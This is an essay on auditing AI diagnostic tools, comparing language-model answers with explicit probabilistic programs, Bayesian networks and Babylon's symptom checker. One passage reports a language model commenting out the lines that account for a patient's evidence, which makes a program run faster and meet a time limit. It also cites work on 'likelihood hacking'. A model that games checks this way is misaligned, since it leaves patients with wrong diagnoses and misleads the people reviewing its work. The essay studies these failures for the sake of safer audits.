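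| Condition | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 3% | 8% | 50% |
| Blocked blood flow to the heart | 2–11% | 11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

The model did far better than clinicians on breast cancer and the heart condition. For urinary tract infection, its estimate of 90% after a positive test was about 80 percentage points too high. Its estimate before the test was 15%, compared with a reference range of 0% to 1%. If we use the top of each reference range, a positive result should multiply the odds of infection by about nine, which would raise 15% to about 61%. Reaching 90% implies that the model multiplied the odds by about 50. It therefore overestimated both how common the infection was and how much a positive result raised the odds.

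The clinicians made much the same errors, moving from 20% before the test to 80% after it. Many of them would presumably have read a program containing o1-preview's assumptions and found nothing wrong, even though a program seems easier to audit because it would put the two errors on separate lines. Comparing the answers with an outside reference exposed the mistake, which is about the best argument for judging by results.

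Other evidence suggests that language models handle uncertainty less well than their diagnostic scores imply. When Nori and colleagues reviewed cases in which o3 and the panel disagreed, o3 often seemed to anchor on its first impression. A test that presents every finding and then scores the final answer can miss this fault, because the later findings may lead the model to the right diagnosis even if it settled on an answer too soon.

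Qiu and colleagues studied a related weakness in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked models to recommend flights to a user, whose preferences could be inferred from earlier choices. The models learned less from each new choice than they would have by Bayesian calculation, but they improved after training on the answers from that calculation. The models included Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which are now old, and recommending flights is very different from medical reasoning.

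A more recent model did better on a different kind of test. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) tested whether the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave consistent answers when asked how likely each candidate was to win various states in the 2020 US presidential election. A candidate can't be more likely to win both Ohio and Michigan than to win Ohio. GPT-5 broke this rule in 18.8% of its judgments about two events happening together, while people broke it in 58.5%. GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates in a state added up to almost exactly 100%, while people's totals were off by an average of 25 percentage points.

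GPT-5 was considerably more consistent than people, though it still made an elementary error in nearly one judgment in five. The setup may have understated its consistency, because it had to give first impressions and could see only its last seven answers. A probabilistic program can't make this error when both figures come from the same simulated patients, because every patient with two diseases also has each of them. But a program can be perfectly consistent and still inaccurate, for example if it gives the patient with the suspected urinary infection a 90% chance of having it.

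### From a test score to the next patient

A system that is correct about 83% of the time gives about 17 patients in 100 the wrong diagnosis, and the score doesn't show which ones. Drug trials have the same limitation, since they can't show whether a drug will help a particular person. But a doctor can often see that a drug isn't working and stop it, while a wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed for months, particularly if the resulting treatment relieves the symptoms.

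A calibrated probability would help here, because the doctor could take more care with patients for whom the system reported 50% than with those for whom it reported 95%. A hospital can test calibration without inspecting the model, so this is an argument for better outcome tests as much as for readable code. But the doctor of a patient in the 50% group still has to decide what to do next, and a list of assumptions would at least suggest which fact to check first.

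An average can also hide a group for whom the system works badly. If it is right for only 40% of a group that makes up one-twentieth of patients, and for 85% of everyone else, its overall score is still about 83%. Small studies can't rule this out. Among the 76 emergency patients, a group of that size would have about four members. Even if o1 had been right about all four, its true accuracy for the group could plausibly be below 50%.

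The emergency study also left out everyone the hospital sent home, who may well have had milder or more ambiguous problems. Brodeur and colleagues warn that performance may differ in other specialties and places, and for other kinds of patients. Reading a program wouldn't show how well it works for these people either, but a reader might notice that it uses a prior from the wrong population.

The comparison with drugs is weakest after approval, because a pill keeps the same chemical while new versions replace a language model. OpenAI released o1-preview more than 19 months before Brodeur and colleagues published their paper in *Science*, and they acknowledge that newer models had already replaced it. They expect the newer models to do at least as well. That is a reasonable guess about average accuracy, but it's less safe for any particular disease, because a new version could be more accurate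 overall and still be worse at recognizing meningitis.

Rerunning a benchmark after each update is easy. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the diagnostic model at about 15 cents a case, so all 304 cases would cost less than $50, not counting the models that play the patient and mark the answers. A trial with real patients takes months or years, and by the time the results are out, the hospital may be using a different model.

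## The case for validating one reusable model

A hospital could avoid this problem by putting the medical knowledge into an explicit model that changes only when somebody edits it. Language models might help build it by drafting rules or estimating probabilities. Experts would then check the assumptions, researchers would test the finished model on patients, and the hospital would use the tested version for everyone.

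The main advantage of a reusable model is that one audit can serve many patients. Suppose specialists spend 400 hours checking a model that a health service uses for 100,000 patients, or about 14 seconds per patient. If doctors instead spent five minutes reading a new program for each patient, they would need more than 8,000 hours, and they would have to fit that reading in while treating people.

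A hospital can also check a reusable model's calibration on many patients, whereas a program written for one patient has only one outcome to check against. Researchers could test the pipeline that writes the programs, but a doctor couldn't tell from good average performance whether a particular program is good. In the MedMSA demonstration, some programs for the clicking-chest case included a collapsed lung and others left it out.

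The drawback of a reusable model is its fixed list of candidate diseases. If a patient's disease isn't on the list, the model may assign a high probability to the wrong disease because it is the best match on the list. A program generated for each patient can add a tropical infection because the patient mentions a trip. But a fixed list omits the same conditions every time, so a hospital can publish the gaps and keep the affected patients away from the system.

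### Abdominal pain in Leeds

The idea is more than 50 years old. The surgeon Timothy de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds wrote a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, which the survey *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* dates to 1971. Acute abdominal pain was a good target because it has a limited number of common causes, some of them need urgent surgery, and the operation often shows whether the diagnosis was correct.

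*Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (1972) describes a program that chose among seven diagnoses, including appendicitis, a perforated ulcer and pain with no specific cause. The program applied Bayes' rule to each patient's findings, using frequencies that de Dombal and colleagues had counted in earlier patients. They reported that it was right for 91.8% of 304 patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient.

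A second Leeds trial that year compared two sources for the program's probabilities. With frequencies from real patients, the program was right about 91% of the time. With estimates from experienced clinicians, its accuracy fell to about 82%, only slightly better than the doctors' own. This is a problem for using a language model to supply the probabilities, since those are estimates too.

The program did worse when researchers in Copenhagen tried it on Danish patients. Another hospital may see a different mix of diseases, and its doctors may judge signs such as rebound tenderness differently. So both the priors and the likelihoods can be wrong there, even if every number was right in Leeds.

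Computer support still seemed to help elsewhere. In a British study of eight hospitals and nearly 17,000 patients, published in 1986, the accuracy of doctors' initial diagnoses rose from about 46% to 65% after the hospitals introduced the program. But the doctors also began to fill in a structured form for each patient and received regular feedback on their performance. Some of the improvement probably came from asking better questions, which doesn't require a computer. This history supports validating a reusable model, but the validation needs to be repeated at each new hospital.

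### From seven diagnoses to more than 500

Doctors at the University of Pittsburgh tried to cover all of internal medicine in a system called INTERNIST-I. For each disease, they went through the literature, listed the findings, and scored how often each one occurred and how strongly it suggested the disease. By the early 1980s, they had put about 15 person-years into the system.

In 1991 Michael Shwe and colleagues at Stanford converted the scores from this project into probabilities to build QMR-DT, a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and their dependencies, with a probability table or formula for each variable. QMR-DT covered more than 500 diseases and about 4,000 findings, with some 40,000 links between them.

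A full probability table would have been impractical at this size. In such a table, a symptom with 20 possible causes needs a separate probability for each of the more than a million combinations of those causes. QMR-DT instead used the noisy-OR, as in the influenza and meningitis example. The noisy-OR needs only 21 numbers for the same symptom, one for each disease and one for unexplained cases.

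Even so, calculating exact answers was hard. Under a noisy-OR, the probability that a finding is absent is a simple product:

P(absent) = (1 − u) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

Here u is the chance that the finding appears without a listed cause, and each of the patient's diseases has its own q, the chance that the disease produces the finding. Absent findings are easy to handle because the product splits into a separate factor for each disease. The probability that a finding is present is one minus the product, which does not split this way. Two present findings give four terms, since (1 − A)(1 − B) = 1 − A − B + AB. Each further present finding doubles the number of terms, so 10 findings give 1,024 terms, and 30 findings, which a complicated hospital patient can easily have, give more than a billion.

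Shwe and colleagues therefore relied on random sampling. Plain rejection sampling would have discarded almost every simulated patient, so they needed a more efficient method, and the error in such methods' answers can be hard to judge. An auditor of a large network also has to check the inference, which an auditor of a small generated program can mostly assume is correct.

Maintaining the model also takes work. To add a blood test, someone must estimate how often it is positive in each disease it might be relevant to. Adding a disease can change the model's answers about other diseases, because they are alternative explanations for the same symptoms, so somebody should rerun the old test cases after each edit. Few institutions will pay doctors to do this for decades.

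### Language models as builders

Language models could make much of this work easier. In ProbMedTOD, for example, a language model estimates the probabilities for a diagnostic network. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write ordinary Python rules instead, partly because early expert systems depended heavily on knowledge that people entered by hand.

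The language model starts with two summaries. One describes the training data, including how each measurement relates to the outcome. The other, written by the language model itself, gives medical reasons for using each measurement and suggests cutoffs. The model then writes a function whose rules sort patients into two groups, such as depressed and not depressed. After each version, it is given examples of patients the rules got wrong, as well as patients the previous version got right but the new one got wrong. It makes a small edit and tries again. The software keeps every valid version and selects the one that does best on a separate set of patients. The selected rules then run without the language model.

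In tests of one critical care model, the first version caught about 95% of the patients with the outcome but correctly cleared only 15% of the others. The ninth revision was much better balanced. A doctor who received the first version at the bedside would not have had these test results.

The two tasks in the main experiments were predicting depression from blood chemistry and predicting an outcome in critical care. Half of the test patients were positive, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Logistic regression, in the table below, is a decades-old method that adds up weighted measurements, and LightGBM combines many decision trees into a model that is hard to read.

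| Method | Depression, 10 training cases | Depression, 3,000 | Critical care, 10 training cases | Critical care, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Heuristic Learning | 53.3% | 56.1% | 64.1% | 70.5% |
| Logistic regression | 55.5% | 63.3% | 57.3% | 75.8% |
| LightGBM | 50.0% | 68.8% | 50.0% | 74.9% |

The language model's medical knowledge clearly helped when there were only ten critical care cases to learn from. With 3,000 cases, the rules were less accurate than logistic regression on both tasks. That is a poor result for the method because logistic regression is also readable, so a hospital with a few thousand records could have had a more accurate explicit model without a language model.

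Xu, Yang and colleagues nevertheless call the performance comparable to that of leading methods. They rely largely on the F1 score, which combines the share of positive patients a method finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. With 3,000 training cases, their rules for depression scored 0.621, below the 0.667 that a program would score on these test sets if it labeled everyone depressed.

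The paper also simulated a hospital switching from recording one set of sepsis criteria to another. With data from 40 patients under the new criteria, revising the old rules gave 58.9% accuracy and starting from scratch gave 59.1%. Revising the rules left a record of what had changed, which is useful for an audit, but didn't make them more accurate than starting from scratch. The paper presents the rules as auditable but reports no test in which clinicians audited them.

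Another project is closer to how doctors diagnose patients. In *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) use language models to draft a shared set of rules that doctors can then edit. The rules are written in Prolog, a logic programming language. On one public dataset, the system's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 44.8% of cases, compared with 39.0% for GPT-4o, which is now a very old model.

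One of their sample rules diagnoses a heart attack if the patient has chest pain and a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A cardiologist might object that troponin can still be normal in the first hours of a heart attack. A shared model is ideal for fixing this sort of error, since one correction would protect every later patient.

The system also shows two ways a single audit can fall short. A language model must translate each patient's story into facts the rules can use, and if it misreads "a tight belt around the chest", even perfect rules will give a bad answer. The software can also adjust its own weights and conditions as new cases come in. It saves every version, so doctors can look up what changed, but the rules in use may no longer be the ones experts approved.

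*DoAtlas-1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the reusable approach to treatments. It turns 1,445 effect estimates from 754 studies into entries that a computer can query. Each entry records the patient population, the treatments compared, the outcome, the time period and the effect size with its uncertainty. For example, a query about the drug dapagliflozin in a certain kind of heart failure returns a 27% relative reduction in worsening heart failure or cardiovascular death, along with the source. If no entry fits, the system returns a warning instead of a number. A diagnostic model with a fixed candidate list would benefit from a similar warning when no candidate fits.

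Three epidemiologists reviewed a random sample of 200 entries and found that 98.5% preserved the meaning of the original. Nobody has to repeat that review for the next patient. In a separate comparison with the source records, the patient population was the least accurate field, at 92.7%. Errors in that field are worrying because even a correct number misleads when it comes from a different population.

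The explicit format also exposes a design mistake. In one trial, the eczema drug abrocitinib beat a placebo by 22 percentage points and came out 3.5 points behind another drug, dupilumab. Both results can easily be true, but Li and colleagues list them as a conflict because their system groups results by the type of comparison without requiring the same comparison treatment. Li and colleagues report that their conflict detector raised no false alarms, but they scored it against its own definition of a conflict, so a flaw in the definition couldn't lower the score.

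### Babylon's symptom checker

The largest real-world test of an explicit diagnostic model may be the symptom checker from Babylon Health, a London company. By late 2019 people had used it more than 1.7 million times, according to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019). Users typed their symptoms, answered a chatbot's questions and received a list of possible causes with advice on where to seek care.

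*A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020) describes the model as a Bayesian network that linked risk factors to diseases and diseases to symptoms, with the same noisy-OR as QMR-DT. Disease priors came mostly from epidemiological data and varied with age, sex and region, so the company could adjust the model for a new country. This might have reduced the problem the Leeds program had in Copenhagen. The likelihoods came from several medical experts, though experts' estimates had done worse in Leeds.

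Babylon tested the network in June 2018 on 100 written cases, with general practitioners playing the patients. The system listed the correct condition 80.0% of the time, compared with an average of 83.9% for seven doctors. An independent judge rated the system's advice on where to seek care safe in 97.0% of cases, and the doctors' advice safe in 93.1%.

But the test couldn't measure how much the fixed list of candidate diagnoses limited the system, because every case involved a condition the system covered and the doctors had to choose from the same list. The preprint *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) notes that the list left out skin, pregnancy-related and children's conditions. Doctors in a real surgery see all three every day. Critics writing in *The Lancet* concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that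 the system would outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might do significantly worse. Undark reported that no randomized trial had tested it on real patients.

In September 2019 an NHS consultant who posted anonymously as Dr Murphy entered the same case into the app twice, changing only the patient's sex. The patient was a 59-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea. The app suggested depression or a panic attack for the woman, but for the man it also suggested serious heart problems and advised going to the emergency department or calling an ambulance.

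Babylon's reply began, "We know that it looked bad. But we can explain it." Sharkey's *A GP App Endorsed By The NHS Has Been Criticised* reports that the company said the checker was not a diagnostic tool and was not meant to highlight an unlikely worst case. Babylon also acknowledged that it had plenty of work to do on bias.

The explanation is at least possible. Women in their fifties have fewer heart attacks than men of the same age, and Baker and colleagues say that the app showed a condition only if it passed a threshold that depended on its probability and severity. Suppose the threshold for a heart attack is 15% and a man's symptoms give him a 20% chance, or odds of one to four. If the prior odds for a woman are half as high, the same symptoms give her odds of one to eight, or 11%, so the app warns the man but not the woman. The arithmetic is correct, but the app should warn her too,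 because an 11% chance of a heart attack is ample reason to call an ambulance.

Other explanations are just as plausible. Sharkey cites research from the British Heart Foundation that women having a heart attack are 50% more likely than men to receive the wrong diagnosis, so the records behind the prior could undercount women's heart attacks. The experts might also have based their likelihoods on how heart attacks usually look in men. Each explanation would need a different fix, and someone with access to the model could probably work out which one applies in an afternoon.

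Later tests suggest that the patient's sex wasn't the only problem. The consultant, an oncologist named David Watkins, demonstrated the app to the BBC's *Newsnight* by entering the details of an older male smoker with chest pain. According to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11*, the app suggested gastritis or a sickle cell crisis and advised seeing a GP within six hours. Medical Brief describes a newspaper's test with an obese 66-year-old male smoker who had sudden chest pain and heavy sweating. The app put the chance of a panic attack at nine in ten and didn't mention a heart attack.

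### Who gets to look inside

Babylon's chief scientist told Undark that the company's clinicians and engineers could "look under the hood" and follow the checker's reasoning. This helped them, but outsiders had no such access, and the published papers only summarized the system. Although the checker was an explicit Bayesian network, Watkins had to treat it as a black box, typing in cases and recording the results.

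He found problems anyway, which supports judging systems by their results. Babylon called him a troll and said that only 100 of his 2,400 tests had raised concerns. That rate, about 4%, is a poor guide to the risk for ordinary users, which could be higher or lower, because he chose his cases to look for failures. The company also said it had invited him to test the system and meet its doctors. Such an invitation is better than nothing, but it lets the owner decide who inspects the model and when.

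Inspection by the owner can be useful. Sharkey relays a *Forbes* report that, before one launch, Babylon's own medical staff reviewed the 100 outcomes the chatbot suggested most often. They found that 10% to 15% missed warning signs of a serious illness or were wrong, and the company delayed the launch. Babylon called the report's claims defamatory. If the report is right, the review caught dangerous errors, but some doctors remained worried after the delay, and patients couldn't tell whether the company had fixed everything.

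A regulator could have examined the software on the public's behalf. Watkins raised his concerns with the UK's medical devices regulator in February 2019 and received a response in August, according to Pulse Today, but he felt the necessary measures weren't being taken and went public. Lintern (2021), in *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app*, reports that in March 2021 the regulator said it had concerns about this kind of software.

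These problems aren't specific to Bayesian networks. A company could as easily hide the programs that a system like MedMSA writes, and Xu, Yang and colleagues have put the code for their method online. But the case for auditing a model once depends on who audits it. Doctors who rely on someone else's audit need to know that the auditors were independent and saw the whole model, including the thresholds that determine what patients are told. They also need someone to keep checking it. Babylon filed for bankruptcy on September 5, 2023 (Powell, 2026, *Deceptive Stories About Scale*), so a health service that adopts a reusable model would be wise to secure its own copy and the right to inspect and correct it.

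## Errors that reading the code reveals

What an inspector can find is easiest to judge on a program short enough to check by hand. MedMSA wrote one for Sean, the teenage athlete with a clicking noise in his chest, and Collins and colleagues published part of it. This is a shortened version that uses the program's numbers for a teenage athlete:

```
var sean = function() {
  var ailment = categorical({
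    vs: ['heart attack', 'pneumothorax', 'sports injury', 'other'],
    ps: [0.0001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.1]
  });
  var clicking = (ailment == 'heart attack' && flip(0.1)) ||
                 (ailment == 'pneumothorax' && flip(0.9)) ||
                 (ailment == 'sports injury' && flip(0.2)) ||
                 (ailment == 'other' && flip(0.01));
  condition(clicking);
  return ailment;
};
```

The first statement draws one of four ailments, using the weights in `ps`. The second sets each ailment's chance of producing the noise (`&&` means "and", `||` means "or"). The `condition` line keeps only the simulated patients who have the noise.

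An auditor can work out the answer on paper. Multiply each weight by the chance of the noise, then divide each product by the total of all four, which is 0.03001:

| Condition | Weight | Share before the noise | Weight × chance of noise | Share after the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.0001 | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.03% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.01 | 4.8% | 0.009 | 30% |
| Sports injury | 0.1 | 47.6% | 0.02 | 67% |
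| Other | 0.1 | 47.6% | 0.001 | 3% |

The published excerpt omits the lines for chest pain and lightheadedness, so these percentages are not MedMSA's results for Sean. They show the effect of the noise alone, which makes a collapsed lung about six times as likely as before.

The auditor can also use the table to see which numbers most affect the result. Doubling the weight of a heart attack raises its probability only from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,500. But if a sports injury produced the noise 2% of the time instead of 20%, the probability of pneumothorax would rise from 30% to 75%, so a doctor with little time should check the sports injury line first.

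Some errors stop the program, so nobody has to read the code to find them. *RefineStat* (2025), which describes a method for getting better probabilistic programs out of language models, lists several that the models still make. They sometimes call functions that don't exist. They also write `sd` where current versions of PyMC, a Python library, expect `sigma`, and may do so again after the software has rejected it. The errors that follow are more dangerous because WebPPL would run the program anyway, and someone could receive a wrong diagnosis.

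### Weights that do not add up to one

The variable names in the original program label the four weights as probabilities, but the weights add up to 0.2101, and the probabilities of all the possible ailments should total 1. According to WebPPL's *Distributions*, the language accepts such weights and makes each probability proportional to its weight, which here means dividing each weight by 0.2101. "Other" therefore starts at 48% rather than the 10% its weight suggests, and a heart attack starts at 1 in 2,101 rather than 1 in 10,000.

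Whether this is a mistake depends on what the weights mean. If they are rates among all teenagers, then 79% of teenagers have none of these ailments, and it makes sense to leave them out when the patient is clearly unwell. But if "other" is supposed to cover everything the program doesn't name, it should have received the missing 79%. The noise would then leave pneumothorax at 24% instead of 30%, and "other" at 23% instead of 3%. The physician who reviewed MedMSA complained about the size of "other", so it's worth asking what that 0.1 means.

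Rescaling also affects edits. A doctor who thinks pneumothorax should start at 2% might change 0.01 to 0.02, and would get 9%.

A reader who thinks to add the four numbers can find all this. A test run would help only if the tester printed the starting probabilities, because the final ones add up to 100% either way. Whether the software reports an error depends on the language. Stan, another probabilistic language, requires probabilities that sum to one, according to the *Categorical Distribution* section of its manual. The same weights would violate that requirement, and the language model would have to assign the other 79%.

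The equivalent in an end-to-end answer would be a list of diagnoses whose probabilities add up to 21%, which a doctor could spot without seeing any code. But a chatbot's list usually adds up to about 100%, and then the doctor can't tell how much of that, if any, the model set aside for diseases it didn't include.

### Evidence that never reaches the calculation

In WebPPL, as in JavaScript, two slashes turn the rest of a line into a comment. A program containing `// condition(clicking);` therefore ignores the clicking, although it appears to take it into account. Collins and colleagues found that their language model sometimes commented out its conditioning statements, and they added an automatic step to remove the slashes. They don't report how many programs needed it.

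In Sean's program, those two characters would disable the `condition` line and leave the probability of pneumothorax at its starting value of about 5%. The compiler, the software that turns code into something the computer can run, would report no error because comments are legal. The faulty program would also finish sooner, making it more likely to meet MedMSA's time limit, because rejection sampling would keep every simulated patient instead of discarding about six of every seven.

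A reader who checks each of the patient's findings against the `condition` lines will immediately see any that are missing. A tester can also remove a finding from the case and run the program again. If the answer doesn't change, the program wasn't using that finding.

A chatbot that ignored the noise might also answer 5%, perhaps after a paragraph about how worrying such noises are. The doctor couldn't tell whether it had ignored the noise or treated it as weak evidence. In code, ignored evidence has a `condition` line that is commented out or missing. Weak evidence has a working `condition` line and likelihoods that are nearly the same for every disease.

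A WebPPL program can also lose evidence in subtler ways. Programs use the `observe` statement for measurements such as blood troponin level. According to WebPPL's own page on *Conditioning*, no conditioning takes place when the measured value is undefined. Looking up a misspelled field in a JavaScript record gives `undefined` instead of an error. So a program that looked up `troponin` in a record where the field is named `Troponin` could run as if nobody had done the test.

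The opposite mistake is to count the same evidence twice. In the original program, the ailment line uses `mem`, which stores the result for each patient, so Sean has the same ailment every time the program looks it up. The line for the noise doesn't use `mem`, so the program draws a new random value each time another line calls it. If the language model wrote one `condition` for "clicking" and another for "crunching", and both called that line, the program would treat one noise as two independent findings. The probability of pneumothorax would rise from 30% to 67%, and that of a sports injury would fall from 67% to 33%.

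Collins and colleagues' repair, which removes the slashes in front of `condition` lines, could make a program count the same evidence twice. If the language model commented out one `condition` line and wrote a better version below it, both lines would run after the repair. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeStan, a stricter version of Stan in which a program must use each data variable exactly once. A check of the program's text can therefore flag unused or double-counted evidence before the program runs.

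People make these slips too. The example program about Marie, which Collins and colleagues wrote for the language model to imitate, has a function that is supposed to check whether a given patient has ulcerative colitis, but it always looks up Marie's ailment. This does no harm when Marie is the only patient. But if the language model copied the line into Sean's program and changed only the disease, the program would create a second patient called Marie, who has none of Sean's symptoms, and report her chance of a heart attack as his. A reader who compared the names in the code with the name in the case would catch the error.

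### Two spellings of one disease

Suppose someone plants an error in Sean's program. They write "heart attack" and "sports injury" with a space in the list of ailments, but `heart_attack` and `sports_injury` with an underscore in the lines for the noise. The computer compares the names as text, so they never match, and no simulated patient with a heart attack or a sports injury ever has the noise. The `condition` line then discards all of these patients. Pneumothorax rises from 30% to 90%, and "other" makes up the remaining 10%.

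The program still runs. WebPPL's *Language Overview* describes the language as a subset of JavaScript with probability added, and JavaScript allows comparisons between two pieces of text that can never match. A misspelled function name stops the program, but a misspelled disease name lets it continue and give a confident wrong answer. In Sean's case, the error might lead a doctor to order an urgent X-ray for a pulled muscle. In a program for a 60-year-old, the same error in the line for chest pain would give a heart attack zero probability.

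A doctor checking whether the program makes medical sense may well miss an underscore. A test run gives a better clue. A sports injury should appear in about 3,300 of 5,000 samples, so a tester who knew this would see that something was wrong when it never appeared. The absence of a heart attack is weak evidence of an error, because even the correct program would return a heart attack fewer than two times in 5,000 samples.

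Other languages can catch the mismatch automatically. TypeScript, a stricter relative of JavaScript, reports an error when a program compares two labels that can never be equal, as a lesson in the online programming course Execute Program shows. Flow's *Literal Types* describes a similar check for ordinary JavaScript that rejects any value outside a declared list. Both checks work only if the program declares the four ailments as the only permitted values. If it declares them as ordinary text, the misspelled label may still pass.

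A chatbot answering directly would be unlikely to make this mistake, because a language model treats "heart attack" and "heart_attack" as the same disease. So the program adds a risk. The closest equivalent in a direct answer would be to list sports injury as a possibility at the start and never mention it again.

A similar problem affected QRISK2, a formula that British GPs use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The software company TPP had built it into SystmOne, its patient record system. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), QRISK2 and SystmOne used different coding schemes for medical conditions. TPP said that some codes had been left out, that others had been mistranslated between the schemes, and that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected.

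NHS England said in a letter, reproduced in Pulse Today's *In full*, that TPP found the errors in April 2016 and that scores since 2009 might have been wrong. Scores weren't affected if a doctor cleared the calculator and typed in the patient's details by hand. Comparing those scores with the ones calculated from the same patients' records could have exposed the problem years earlier. Reading the formula wouldn't have helped, because the fault was in how the records were translated into its inputs.

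The harm seems to have been limited. The UK regulator, MHRA (2016), confirmed that the errors could have made scores too high or too low but judged the overall risk to patients low. Most differences were small, and they mattered mainly for patients whose corrected score fell on the other side of the treatment threshold. An error that moves each score by a point or two can go unnoticed for seven years. A mismatch like the one planted in Sean's program would be much easier to notice, since it triples the probability of a collapsed lung.

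MedMSA also has to match names between programs, because one program may use "pneumothorax" and another "collapsed lung". If nobody combined them, a disease with a 30% probability could appear as two entries of 15% and drop below one with 20%. Collins and colleagues had the language model group the names and then checked the groups by hand. The model had kept "anxiety disorder" and "anxiety attack" apart, and the researchers merged them. A psychiatrist might prefer to keep them apart, since one is a lasting condition and the other an episode. The grouping affects the final list but doesn't appear in any of the programs, so an auditor needs to see it too.

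### A missing link between exercise and heart attacks

The original program sets the weight for a heart attack based only on whether the patient is a teenager. For pneumothorax and sports injuries, it uses whether the patient is an athlete. Collins and colleagues point out that one might expect being an athlete to lower the chance of a heart attack as well, but no line in the excerpt accounts for this.

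A reader can find an omission only by knowing what the program should include. Code makes this easier by showing which factors the program uses at each step. For example, a cardiologist can see that the line setting the weight for a heart attack mentions only age, then consider the other risk factors one by one. The compiler won't flag a missing risk factor, because the program is still valid without it.

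A test run could actually mislead here. Suppose a tester runs the program for two teenagers with the noise, one an athlete and the other not. The weights for the non-athlete are 0.001 for pneumothorax and 0.01 for a sports injury, with the other two unchanged. The results for a heart attack would be:

| Teenager with the noise | Weight for a heart attack | Probability of a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
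| Athlete | 0.0001 | 1 in 3,001 |
| Not an athlete | 0.0001 | 1 in 391 |

The program gives a heart attack the same weight for both teenagers. The athlete's probability is nearly eight times lower only because athletes have more sports injuries and collapsed lungs in this program, which leaves a smaller share for everything else. The tester would probably conclude from the lower probability that the program already accounts for the benefits of exercise. A more careful tester could compare heart attacks with "other" and find the same ratio in both cases, 1 to 100, but reading the line of code is quicker.

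Changing the weight also shows whether the omission matters. If a cardiologist decided that athletes have half the risk and changed the weight to 0.00005, Sean's chance of a heart attack would fall from 1 in 3,001 to 1 in 6,001, and no doctor would treat him differently. For an adult athlete, the program uses a weight of 0.01, and halving it would lower the starting probability from 4.5% to 2.3%. That might change what a doctor does next, so the line is worth fixing before anyone reuses the program for an older patient.

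An end-to-end answer can hide the omission of a relevant fact from the estimate. For example, "as a young athlete, Sean is at low risk of a heart attack" suggests that the model took his fitness into account, but the probability might have been the same without it. A doctor could ask again about a patient who doesn't exercise, but if the number changed, there would be no code to show why.

### A sketch that runs backward

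Before MedMSA's language model writes the code, it lists which variables depend on which. Collins and colleagues reproduce one of these lists for the clicking case, and it has the main relationship backward. It makes Sean's ailment depend on his chest pain, his lightheadedness and the noise, as well as on his age and athletic status. A collapsed lung causes a noise, not the other way around. The example about Marie, which the language model was given, had the direction right.

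The published program for the same case also has the order right, drawing the ailment first and then deciding whether it produces the noise, so the backward list did no damage there. But a busy doctor would most like to read the list and the prose that goes with it, because they contain no code. A doctor who approved them might be approving something the program doesn't do. Wong and colleagues included the list to help the language model write the code, not to summarize the program for auditors, and they expected it to become less necessary as models improved.

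If the code followed the backward list, it would need a probability for each ailment given every combination of the facts. Five yes-or-no facts have 32 combinations, and each combination needs three numbers to divide 100% among four ailments, for a total of 96. Going from ailment to symptom takes about 19 numbers, with seven weights and 12 likelihoods (four for each of the three symptoms).

A bigger problem is that one of the 32 rows would describe Sean exactly, and the language model would have written his diagnosis into it. Conditioning would just select that row and return the model's end-to-end answer, with no separate prior or likelihood for a doctor to question. If the hospital later learned that collapsed lungs were twice as common among its patients as the program assumed, there would be no single line to change.

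People building expert systems knew about this choice long before language models. They usually asked experts to reason from evidence to diagnosis, because the system would be used that way. In *Thinking Backward for Knowledge Acquisition* (1987), Shachter and Heckerman argued that experts find it easier to reason from a hypothesis to the evidence it would produce, because this follows the direction of causation. A lung specialist can say how often a collapsed lung makes a certain noise, but how often that noise means a collapsed lung also depends on which patients come to the clinic. Shachter and Heckerman recommended recording knowledge in the causal direction and letting the machine reverse it, which is what inference does in a probabilistic program.

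The compiler doesn't read the list, and it would accept code written in either direction. Testing the program's predictions may not reveal the error either. Xu and colleagues note that two programs can predict the same data equally well even if one reverses cause and effect, so no test of predictions can distinguish them. A reader can distinguish them by checking whether the line for each symptom refers to the disease or the line for the disease refers to the symptoms.

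Chatbots already answer in the backward direction, from symptoms to disease, because that is what the doctor asks for. The related mistake in an end-to-end answer is to confuse the probability of the symptom given the disease with the probability of the disease given the symptom. A model might take the fact that 90% of collapsed lungs make this noise and report a 90% chance that Sean has one. The program also uses the prior probability of a collapsed lung and gives 30%. This is the same error as in the mammogram example, and a doctor could easily accept it because 90% is the correct figure for the other probability.

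### Errors that are easier to read than to test for

Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that reading code can catch errors that testing misses. They planted errors in statistical programs and called an error visible if a competent programmer could find it in the code without seeing any data. The visible errors included an absurd prior and an assumption that measurements had almost no random variation. Checking only that the programs ran caught none of the planted errors.

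One error that is visible in the code was also among the hardest to detect from data. A program that estimates the chance of a complication from a blood test, for example, should convert the test result to a probability with an S-shaped curve, which always stays between 0 and 1. The faulty version uses a straight line and cuts it off at 0 and 1, so some patients get a probability of exactly 100%. A programmer who knows about the curve can see that it is missing, but Xu and colleagues' full set of statistical checks flagged this kind of error only 26% of the time, even though the checks could compare the faulty program with a correct one.

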